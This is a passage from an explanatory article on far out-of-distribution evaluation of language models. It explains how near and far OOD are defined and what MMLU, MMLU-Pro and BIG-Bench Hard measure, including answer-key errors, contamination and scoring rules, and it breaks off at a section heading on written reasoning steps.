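# Far out-of-distribution benchmarks for language models: what MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval and GPQA each measure

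## What far out-of-distribution means for a language model

A far out-of-distribution benchmark tests a language model on questions that differ in subject, format and skill from its training examples. Researchers use these benchmarks to learn how widely the effects of training spread. In a typical experiment, they train a model on thousands of mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer, and then give it questions about law, word puzzles and biology. If its scores on those questions rise too, the training may have improved a general habit, such as working through a problem in steps. If only the mathematics scores rise, the improvement is probably mostly limited to mathematics. The other scores can also fall, which researchers call forgetting.

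Researchers commonly use four benchmarks as far out-of-distribution tests: MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), AGIEval and GPQA (a "Google-proof" set of graduate science questions). They measure quite different things, and a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran an experiment of this kind on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using the same 48,000 mathematics problems for both. Qwen's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 75.5% to 87.4%. It also rose on two more distant tests, from 42.4% to 47.3% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and from 54.3% to 66.1% on ACPBench, a test of planning. Gemma gained 2 points on MATH500 but fell on both distant tests, from 38.1% to 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond and from 69.3% to 65.0% on ACPBench.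 On a test of tool use, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

Some of these differences are small. Gemma's loss on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of 198 questions and could be noise. The models also started from different points, because Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions. Still, a researcher who tested only science and planning would have concluded that mathematics training spreads widely if they had used only Qwen, and the opposite if they had used only Gemma.

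### How models are trained and scored

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Any later training is called post-training. In one form of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

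In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. This works well for mathematics because the program can compare a final number with the correct one. When a program cannot check the answer, researchers often use a reward model, a second model that has learned to score answers. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also depends on the steps before it. For mathematics, Cheng and colleagues used an outcome reward based on whether the final answer was correct.

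Their training algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with others that the model gives to the same question. For a group of answers with rewards *r*, the standard form of the algorithm gives answer *i* an advantage of

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*.

In this experiment, the model writes sixteen answers to each problem. Suppose four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The calculation doesn't involve law or biology, so any change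 in performance on those subjects is a side effect.

Most of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The tester may also put a few solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting (3-shot means three examples, and zero-shot means none). The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy that random guessing would reach. On a test with four options per question, the chance level is 25%, so Qwen's 42.4% on GPQA-Diamond before training was about 17 points better than guessing.

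How a tester gets an answer from the model also matters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on DeepMind's Gopher model, describes two methods. In one, the model writes an answer. In the other, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each listed option and takes the most probable one as its answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses the second method for MMLU, comparing the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and so on. This method always produces an answer, but it doesn't allow a chain of thought. Having the model write its answer does allow one, but the scoring program then has to find the answer in the text.

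A model can lose many points by answering in the wrong format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that the untrained model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it did not put its answers in the form the scoring program required. SFT raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%. Some of the gain from SFT therefore came from learning the answer format. Training can also make a model worse at giving answers in the required format. After Cheng and colleagues trained their two models by SFT on mathematics, both scored 0.0% on HaluEval, a test that usually calls for a yes or a no, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of zero suggests that the scoring program found no usable answers, and it is weak evidence of what the models had forgotten.

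### Where "near" and "far" come from

A distribution describes which kinds of input a model receives and how often it receives each. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The distinction between near and far OOD grew out of research on detecting unfamiliar inputs so that users can be warned about them. For example, a program trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object will put a picture of an eleventh kind into one of the ten, often with high confidence.

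In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected benchmarks for this problem and sorted the unfamiliar images into two groups. Near-OOD images differ from the training images only in what they show. Far-OOD images also come from an obviously different domain. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near-OOD images included CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD images included MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The team also removed 1,207 images from another near-OOD set because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

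In this scheme, whether a dataset is near or far OOD depends on which dataset the model was trained on. FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, is near OOD for a model trained on handwritten digits and far OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, applied the distinction between near and far OOD to text. If the training data are bank customers' requests to transfer money, a question about an account balance is near OOD, because it comes from the same domain but a different class. If the training data are sentences labelled by sentiment, a question about the first American in space is far OOD. The researchers tested LLaMA models of four sizes as detectors, without further training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best detection methods scored 0.99 or more on far-OOD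 text and between about 0.89 and 0.98 on near-OOD text.

Far out-of-distribution inputs are easier to detect because they are so unusual. Researchers who test generalisation usually assume that these inputs are harder for a model to answer correctly, since the training examples should help less the further a question lies from them.

Even within detection, the scale varies. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) uses four grades: close, mid, far and very far. Far text comes from a different dataset in a different domain, and very far text is computer-generated gibberish. On that scale, a law examination is well short of the far end for a model trained on mathematics.

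### Loose usage for language models

In work on language models, near out-of-distribution (OOD) generally means a slightly different task, such as another kind of mathematics problem, and far OOD means a task that differs in subject, format and skill, such as law or word puzzles. Researchers can measure how close two sets of questions are in meaning, but they usually base claims about distance on the subjects' names instead.

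Papers differ on what counts as out-of-domain. *AgenticMath* (2025) trains a model on mathematics and labels other mathematics sets, including college and Olympiad problems, as "Out-of-Domain (OOD)". *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* likewise reports "out-of-domain transfer" on four mathematical-reasoning benchmarks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) instead counts unseen mathematics sets such as GSM8K, MATH and AIME as in-domain, and only code, science and logic as out-of-domain. It found generally positive transfer to other mathematics sets and more limited generalisation beyond mathematics, so a gain that it counts as in-domain could appear in another paper as evidence of out-of-domain ability.

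Other studies use more distant tests, but these overlap with the training subject. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) evaluates mathematics-trained models on GPQA-Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and calls both out-of-domain. The 500 questions keep MMLU-Pro's mix of subjects, which includes mathematics, law and economics, so a higher total score could come from the mathematics questions alone. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) uses BBH and a programming test as its out-of-domain benchmarks, and reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics kept the scores level or raised them slightly.

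Sometimes "out-of-domain" means any benchmark outside the training subject. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on mathematics and another on code. They counted the code benchmarks as out-of-domain for the mathematics models, and the mathematics benchmarks as out-of-domain for the code models. This treats the two subjects evenly, but the two out-of-domain averages share only three of their six benchmarks. Plain fine-tuning scored 15.65 out of domain after training on mathematics and 35.83 after training on code. This difference does not show that code training generalises better, because the scores come from different tests.

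The label can change even within a single paper. Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large model on mathematics. In *TAPIOCA*, they describe the mathematics part of MMLU as the in-distribution test for this model, but their results table lists "MMLU Math" as OOD. This may be a labelling slip, but both labels are defensible because MMLU's mathematics questions share a subject with the fine-tuning data and differ from it in format.

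### Far from which training data?

Pretraining is the larger difficulty. Before a model trains on 48,000 mathematics problems, it has already trained on a large part of the public internet, including law textbooks, biology lectures and collections of puzzles. A question about contract law is far from the mathematics problems but may be very close to something in the pretraining data. In the worst case, the pretraining data contain the benchmark question itself, which researchers call contamination.

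Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose a definition that takes this into account. Each stage of training has its own distribution, and an input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, for instance if its probability falls below some threshold. The same input can therefore be in-distribution for one stage and OOD for another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Similar instructions may be common in the pretraining data but absent from the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on such an input, the problem is in following the instruction, and more knowledge of code would not help.

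The definition is hard to apply because it requires a sample of the data from each training stage. Post-training sets are often public, but companies seldom publish their pretraining data, which Wang and colleagues class as only partially observable or unobservable. A tester can therefore usually show that a benchmark is far from a model's post-training data, but for most models nobody outside the company can show that it is far from all of the training data.

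Researchers who need a clear boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data build small models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written tales that should contain no spelling mistakes. Misspelled words are therefore new to the model, and the experimenters can control how many it is given. Sharma and colleagues trained a small model to infer straight lines from examples, with slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1. When they widened both ranges to between −2 and 2, the mean squared error rose about 5,000-fold, from 0.000008 to about 0.04. The boundary is known in both experiments, but not when a commercial model is tested on MMLU or GPQA. However, the experiments use much simpler tasks, so they do not show how far a large model's scores would fall outside its pretraining data.

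MMLU is meant to measure knowledge that a model acquired during pretraining, according to *ShapLoRA* (2026), so it cannot sensibly be far from the pretraining data. When researchers call it OOD for a mathematics-trained model, they mean that it is far from the post-training data, which is what OOD normally means without a qualifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when a task's goal or hidden assumptions change.

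"Far OOD" therefore describes a test relative to a stated training set. The claim "GPQA is far OOD" is incomplete without one. A reader can check the claim "GPQA is far OOD relative to these 48,000 mathematics problems" by looking at GPQA and the problems.

This also limits what we can conclude from a gain. Cheng and colleagues point out that if mathematics training raises a model's score in another domain, such as law, the model may have learned a new way to reason, or it may have become more likely to use knowledge and methods it already had. They compared the solution strategies that Qwen used before and after training, using sixteen answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the explanation that the model was drawing on what it already had. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy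 absent from the original model's sixteen answers to the same question. That looks like evidence of new reasoning, although sixteen answers may be too few to include a strategy that the original model used rarely.

### Four benchmarks under one heading

Researchers usually report the four benchmarks together as a measure of general ability. *FlexOlmo* (2025) lists MMLU, MMLU-Pro, AGIEval and BBH among its general-purpose evaluations, separate from its math and code tests. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) group MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BBH, AGIEval and GPQA under the heading "General" and report their unweighted mean. They wanted to check that a method for resisting malicious instructions had not damaged the model's other abilities, and a single number is convenient for that.

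The average doesn't show how scores differ between benchmarks. It stays the same if a model gains 5 points on MMLU and loses 5 on BBH. Two of the five benchmarks belong to the MMLU family, so questions of that kind account for two fifths of the average. Each benchmark has the same weight regardless of size, so if the GPQA score comes from its main set of 448 questions, one GPQA question counts about 31 times as much as one of MMLU's 14,042.

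The same thing happens when whole categories are averaged. Shbita and colleagues also averaged six categories of ability, and their smaller model's overall mean was 66.7 with both their method and ordinary training. The scores for code and for languages other than English had improved, so others must have fallen by a similar amount.

The table compares the four benchmarks. The last column gives the usual reason for a wrong answer, but every benchmark has exceptions. For example, a mathematics question in MMLU may require several steps of reasoning, and a GPQA question may require a long calculation as well as expert knowledge.

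| Benchmark | First released | Number of questions | Answer format | Chance level | What a wrong answer most often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 14,042 in 57 subjects | Multiple choice, four options | 25% | A fact |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | About 6,500 in 23 tasks | Mixed: multiple choice, yes or no, short written answers | Varies by task, from 50% with two options to almost 0% for some written answers | A reasoning step |
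| AGIEval | 2023 | About 8,000 in 20 tasks | Mostly multiple choice, some fill-in answers | About 20–25% on most multiple-choice tasks, almost 0% on fill-in tasks | Exam skill |
| GPQA | 2023 | 448 in the main set, 198 in the Diamond subset | Multiple choice, four options | 25% | Expert knowledge |

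## MMLU: a test of knowledge across 57 subjects

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), when language models were matching human scores on new language tests within about a year. Those tests mostly covered language skills and common sense, but the models had trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books. The team wanted to measure how much of the specialised knowledge in these texts a model could use.

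### Where the questions come from

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination (an admission test for postgraduate study), undergraduate course questions, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at several levels. High School Psychology has questions like those in the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for a licensing exam.

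MMLU has 15,908 questions. Five from each subject serve as solved examples for few-shot prompts, and 1,540 form a validation set for tuning settings. Nearly all the rest are in the test set, which has at least 100 questions per subject. Hendrycks and colleagues report 14,079 test questions, but later papers count 14,042.

Crowd workers with no special expertise answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. The MMLU paper estimates that experts would score 89.8%. This estimate uses the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where that was available, such as about 87% on the medical licensing examination, and an educated guess elsewhere. A claim that a model has passed "expert level" on MMLU therefore compares a measured score with a partly guessed one.

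In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the three smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, reached 48.9%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *MMLU-Pro* that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023 and that most of the leading models of mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%.

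### One question worked through

One College Biology question is about a cancer that appears only in people with two copies of a gene variant, *b*. One person in 400 has the cancer. Assuming the population is in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, the test taker must work out what share of people carry *b* but should not develop the cancer. The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400.

The stored fact is the Hardy-Weinberg rule. Everyone has two copies of the gene. If *b* makes up a share *q* of all the copies, and the other variant makes up *p* = 1 − *q*, then *q*² of the people have two copies of *b* and 2*pq* have exactly one. The rest is a short calculation:

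*q*² = 1/400, so *q* = 1/20 and *p* = 19/20.

2*pq* = 2 × 19/20 × 1/20 = 38/400.

Each wrong option corresponds to a plausible mistake: 1/400 is the share of people with the cancer, 20/400 is the value of *q*, and 19/400 comes from leaving out the factor of two. The arithmetic is easy, but a model needs the rule to set it up.

Many questions require only recall. One in Human Sexuality asks when in pregnancy morning sickness usually occurs (the first trimester). Wang and colleagues describe MMLU as mostly a test of knowledge that requires little reasoning, even in the sciences. Law is a partial exception. One question asks whether a salesman can recover damages after he ignores a warning sign and is injured by explosives buried in a driveway. Answering it requires knowing the legal rule and applying it to the story.

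### Recall, calculation and chain of thought

GPT-3 did much better on recall than on calculation. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were scientific or technical subjects that emphasise mathematics or calculation. It scored 47.4% on College Medicine but only 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics, whereas one would expect a person to do better on the latter. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could complete a list of the order of arithmetic operations, yet it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

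Chain-of-thought prompting helps models calculate but adds little when they only need to recall facts. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On MMLU, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. These questions accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought. The biology question above would probably belong to this group, unlike the question about morning sickness.

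The researchers found no feature that predicted when a chain of thought would help on questions without mathematics. In their survey of earlier papers, however, they found a large gain on one non-mathematical subject, Moral Scenarios. Each question describes two actions and asks for a joint verdict, so a model can judge the actions one at a time and then combine the results.

Wang and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on MMLU and on their harder test, MMLU-Pro. The table gives accuracy in percent.

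| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, chain of thought | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

Chain of thought had mixed effects on MMLU when the MMLU-Pro paper tested it on five models. Two gained about 1.5 points, one hardly changed, and the two smallest lost almost 4, yet the paper concludes that chain of thought hurts performance on MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, all five models gained, GPT-4o by 19 points.

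These results come from 2024 models that were prompted to reason, and they may not hold for models since trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length. They do suggest that if mathematics training mainly improves a model's written step-by-step reasoning, its MMLU gains should appear in the questions that involve calculation. A gain in history or virology would be harder to explain that way, and so more interesting.

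### Letter probabilities and written answers

Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer:" and took the most probable of the four option letters as GPT-3's answer. Letter probabilities take little computation and also show how confident the model is. On a question about the number of chromosomes in human body cells, GPT-3 gave 23 a probability of 97.5%. The correct answer is 46, which is 23 pairs.

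Scoring MMLU by letter probability has a weakness, because fine-tuning can change how a model uses option letters without changing what it knows. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* describes two fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned to answer opinion surveys with option letters, and the other learned to answer questions from a television quiz in a few words. When scored this way on MMLU, the first became less accurate in almost all of the 15 subjects shown, while the second improved.

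The survey-trained model's answers to eight open questions, including one about the capital of France, showed no visible change, but eight questions are far too few to rule out that the survey training destroyed some knowledge. The paper suggests instead that training on the letters of one test confused the model about the letters of another, although it offers no way to check this. Scoring the same two models on written answers would have helped to separate the two explanations.

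When a model writes out its answer, the score depends on the rules for finding the chosen letter. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models, lists the rules its program uses for MMLU-Pro. The program first looks for an option letter at the start of any of the last five lines, then for phrases such as "answer is (X)", and eventually accepts any letter followed by a suitable punctuation mark. One rule exists only to stop the program from counting "A: Let's think step by step" as option A. The report's evaluation also limits each answer to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), so a model that reasons for longer may never reach its answer.

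Wang and colleagues' program searched for each answer with two patterns and picked an option at random if both failed. Suppose two models each choose the right option for 70% of the questions, but the program can't read a fifth of the second model's answers because of their format. The first model scores 70%. The second gets 56% from its readable answers and about 2% from random picks, for a total of about 58%. The 12-point difference would come from formatting alone. More tolerant rules, like those for LFM2, might remove most of it.

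The method can also change the size of a real difference. In the table above, GPT-4o leads GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU by 0.5 points with direct answers and by 2.2 points with chain of thought. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable wordings of the prompt and found that a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by almost 11 in the worst case. A comparison between two training methods therefore needs the same prompt and scoring rules for both, and preferably a second scoring method as a check.

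### Wrong answer keys

Some MMLU questions have no valid answer, and others have the wrong answer in the key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, producing a set of 5,700 questions called MMLU-Redux. The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the answer key listed that option.

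The researchers found faults in more than 9% of the sample. The sample gives every subject the same weight, so they adjusted for the number of questions in each subject and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, or about 900 questions in the test split.

The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In Virology, 57% of the checked questions had one, and in about a third of them the answer key was wrong. In Logical Fallacies, the rate was 26%. In College Chemistry, copying errors sometimes turned part of the question into option A and pushed out option D. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and a Formal Logic question has two equivalent formulas as options but only one is marked correct.

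A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the faulty ones would score about 95%, getting 93.5% from the sound questions and a quarter of the remaining 6.5% from guessing. This is only a rough ceiling, because a model can often work out the intended answer to an unclear question.

Gema and colleagues also report that rankings change when the faulty questions are removed. In Virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3.1 405B by 0.60 to 0.57 on all questions but trailed it by 0.91 to 0.93 on the sound ones. Only 43 of the 100 rechecked questions were sound, so Llama's lead amounts to one question. Another of their examples looks like an error, because GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality could fall from 0.91 to 0.43 only if more than four fifths of the questions were faulty. The error rates show that MMLU needs correcting, but these examples are weaker evidence of how much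 the errors distort comparisons between models.

### Leaked questions

MMLU's questions came from public websites, and the complete test has been online since 2020, so contamination is an obvious risk. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3 for it. The wording of a question should be very predictable to a model that has memorised it, so they compared how predictable the questions in each subject were with GPT-3's accuracy in that subject. The correlation was negative, at −0.43 without solved examples and −0.56 with them, and they concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions. They also noted that most of the sources kept questions and answers on separate pages. But a comparison of whole subjects would miss a few memorised questions scattered among them, and this one did not cover later models.

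In MMLU-Redux, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions in Professional Law and Formal Logic as on the sound ones. A model that reasons correctly should rarely agree with a wrong answer key, and Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the published answers. But some of the faulty questions are merely unclear, so their keys may still be the best choice. Neither study gives a rate of leakage.

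Researchers can also include MMLU questions in post-training on purpose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned small models on 5,000 MMLU questions with answers from a larger model, to see whether the larger model's opinions would carry over. For a model trained this way, MMLU is no longer far out-of-distribution, even if none of the 5,000 questions came from the test split.

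### Answers from the options alone

A model can sometimes find the right option without seeing the question, for example because the wrong options are less carefully worded. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which models saw only the answer options. In 11 of 12 settings, the models did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. A score above 25% on a four-option test therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the questions.

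A more ordinary shortcut is elimination. A model that cannot recognise the right answer can still reach it by rejecting the three wrong ones, which takes some knowledge, but less than recognising the answer would. Eltahir and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU-Pro by merging the options from three questions on the same topic into one list of about 30 and having the model match each question with its answer. The score of a model that recognises the right answers should not drop, while a model that relies on elimination has many more plausible options to reject.

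Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.6% to 25.0%. Some models also changed order. Gemma 4 26B beat gpt-oss-20b on the ordinary questions, 72.5% to 68.1%, but lost on the merged lists, 51.8% to 55.2%. To check whether the longer prompt explained part of the drop, the team ran a control on a reading test. They kept the list equally long but filled it with answers to unrelated questions, and every text model scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

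### What MMLU-Pro changed

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro because MMLU no longer separated the best models. They merged the 57 subjects into 14 and discarded questions as too easy if more than four of eight small models answered them correctly. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, including 60% of those in business and 57% in history, but only 16% in mathematics. They then added harder problems from a science and engineering website and from two collections, TheoremQA and SciBench.

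For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to give each question ten options in total. Experts checked the answers and reviewed "wrong" options that Gemini 1.5 Pro had flagged as possibly correct. The final test has 12,032 questions with 9.47 options on average, so guessing would score about 11%. GPT-4o leads GPT-4-Turbo by about 1 point on MMLU and 9 on MMLU-Pro. Prompt wording usually changes scores by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, less than on MMLU.

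MMLU-Pro also depends somewhat more on reasoning than MMLU does. Experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on the test and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. A method that improves reasoning can therefore raise scores more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU without teaching the model new facts. This matters for the studies that compare rewards on MMLU-Pro.

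MMLU-Pro still has several defects. Discarding questions that models answer correctly tends to keep those with wrong answer keys, since a model that knows the subject will disagree with the key. The reviewers found 350 wrong answers and 385 unusable questions in the material from MMLU, but Gema and colleagues say that some of the original errors survive. All the law, history, philosophy and health questions come from MMLU, so any leak of that test affects them too. More options make lucky guesses rarer, but models can still eliminate wrong options, as the merged lists showed. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds still more wrong options to MMLU-Pro in a version called MMLU-Robust.

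### What one more point can mean

In 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro in tests by Eltahir and colleagues, with extended reasoning switched off. Under the same conditions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, scored 76.5% at its lowest reasoning effort. GPT-4o scored 53.5% with direct answers in 2024. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's faster and cheaper models, so its score means that MMLU-Pro is itself close to saturation. The original MMLU leaves even less room for improvement, since the best models already scored near 87% in 2024 and the ceiling is roughly 95%.

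One point on MMLU is about 140 questions, too many to dismiss as sampling error alone. It may also be a substantial improvement for a model at 88%. If the model only guessed on faulty questions, they would account for about 5 of the 12 points it misses, so one more point would remove about a seventh of its mistakes on sound questions. But changing the prompt or how the model presents its answers can also move the score by several points. Smaller models, which researchers often use in training experiments, have more room to improve, and the harder question for them is which subjects the gain came from.

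If a model's MMLU score rises after mathematics training, the mathematics questions are the first place to check. Wang and colleagues count 1,063 of them, or 7.6% of MMLU, so a 13-point gain on these questions alone would raise the total score by about one point. In MMLU-Pro, where the share is 11%, a 9-point gain would have the same effect. Some questions in other subjects also require calculation. One econometrics question is to find the mean of *y* in the model *y*ₜ = 0.2 + 0.4*y*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ, where *u* averages zero. The mean *m* satisfies *m* = 0.2 + 0.4*m*, so it is about 0.33. MMLU classifies this question as social science, but it is near out-of-distribution for a mathematics-trained model.

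Models with similar overall scores on MMLU-Pro can differ widely by subject. In Wang and colleagues' results, InternMath-20B-Plus, which its developers specialised in mathematics, scored 37.1% overall, and the general-purpose Llama-2-70B scored 37.5%. InternMath scored higher in mathematics (56.1% to 26.8%) but lower in history (20.5% to 45.9%) and law (15.2% to 28.6%). The two models differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mathematics training. To test whether such training affects distant subjects, a researcher would need law and history scores from the same model before and after it.

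## BIG-Bench Hard: reasoning from what the question supplies

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of 23 tasks on which the best language models of 2022 did no better than the average human rater. Many of its questions are short puzzles, such as working out who is lying or following objects as people swap them. MMLU mostly tests whether a model has stored a fact, whereas a typical BBH puzzle supplies the facts, and the model must work out what follows from them. A model can therefore improve on BBH without learning anything new about the world. But some BBH tasks depend on outside knowledge, and the overall score combines both kinds.

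### Choosing 23 tasks from more than 200

Suzgun and colleagues selected BBH in 2022 from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks that researchers had built to find out what models could and could not do. According to Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, they left out any task that

- had more than three subtasks,
- had fewer than 103 examples,
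- had no scores from human raters,
- used a metric other than multiple choice or exact match (the answer must be identical to the one in the key), or
- had a best reported model score above the average human rater's.

The minimum of 103 examples probably allows for three worked examples in the prompt and 100 test questions. The rule on metrics lets a program mark every answer. The last rule made BBH difficult for the models of 2022, but it doesn't distinguish tasks a model couldn't solve at all from tasks it could solve only if it first wrote out its working. The human standard is modest, since it is the average rater's score and not the best one's.

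Some papers, including *ShopX* (2026) and *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), count 27 subtasks instead of 23 because two of the tasks come in three sizes. The shuffled-objects task and logical deduction, in which the model works out the order of several objects from clues, each have versions with three, five and seven objects. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), for example, counts the shuffled-objects versions as three subtasks. Counting each size separately turns the two tasks into six, which with the other 21 makes 27. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Hard*, a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, lists 6,511 questions, or about 241 per subtask. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) list 6,509 in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*

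Two papers can report different BBH scores for the same answers if they count the tasks differently. Shuffled objects and logical deduction make up 9% of an average over 23 tasks, but 22% of an average over 27 subtasks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, uses a third version with 24 subtasks.

### Puzzles that state all the facts

In a shuffled-objects question, several people each start with an object or a partner and then make a series of swaps. For example, Alice, Bob and Claire start out dancing with Rodrigo, Jamie and Patrick. They swap partners three times, and the question is who Claire is dancing with at the end.

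| | Alice's partner | Bob's partner | Claire's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rodrigo | Jamie | Patrick |
| Alice and Bob swap | Jamie | Rodrigo | Patrick |
| Bob and Claire swap | Jamie | Patrick | Rodrigo |
| Alice and Claire swap | Rodrigo | Patrick | Jamie |

The answer is Jamie. The model only needs to apply each swap to the result of the previous one, and knowing about dancing or having seen the names before doesn't help. Missing a single swap will often make the final answer wrong.

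Boolean expressions work in a similar way. One question asks for the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )". The word "not" turns True into False and False into True, so the solution starts with the inner part:

not not True = not False = True.

The whole expression is then "not True", which is False. The model needs to know what "not" means and that it should evaluate brackets first, but these rules are the same for every question. The difficulty is applying them several times without a mistake.

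### Dates and causes

Other BBH tasks require some knowledge that the question doesn't supply, such as how the calendar works. One date question gives tomorrow's date as 11/12/2019 and asks for the date one year before today. Today is 11/11/2019, so the answer is 11/11/2018. If tomorrow were 1 March 2019, the model would also have to know that February had 28 days that year. Almost every model has learned this, so date questions still depend mainly on working through the steps carefully.

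Causal judgement has less definite answers, because they depend on what most people would say. Each question presents a short story and asks whether one event caused another. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a typical story from a collection that partly overlaps with BBH's. A boss tells Billy and Suzy to arrive at nine o'clock, and both do. Their arrival sets off a motion detector that either of them alone would have triggered. The question is whether Billy caused it to go off.

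Of the 25 people who answered, 15 said yes and 10 said no, so the collection's key listed "yes" as correct. A model might reason that the detector would have gone off without Billy, answer "no" and be marked wrong. Kazemi and colleagues later changed the answer to "ambiguous". People also tend to blame an event on whoever broke a rule, even when someone else's action was equally necessary. Better logic alone will not reliably improve a model's score on this task.

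### Why written steps help

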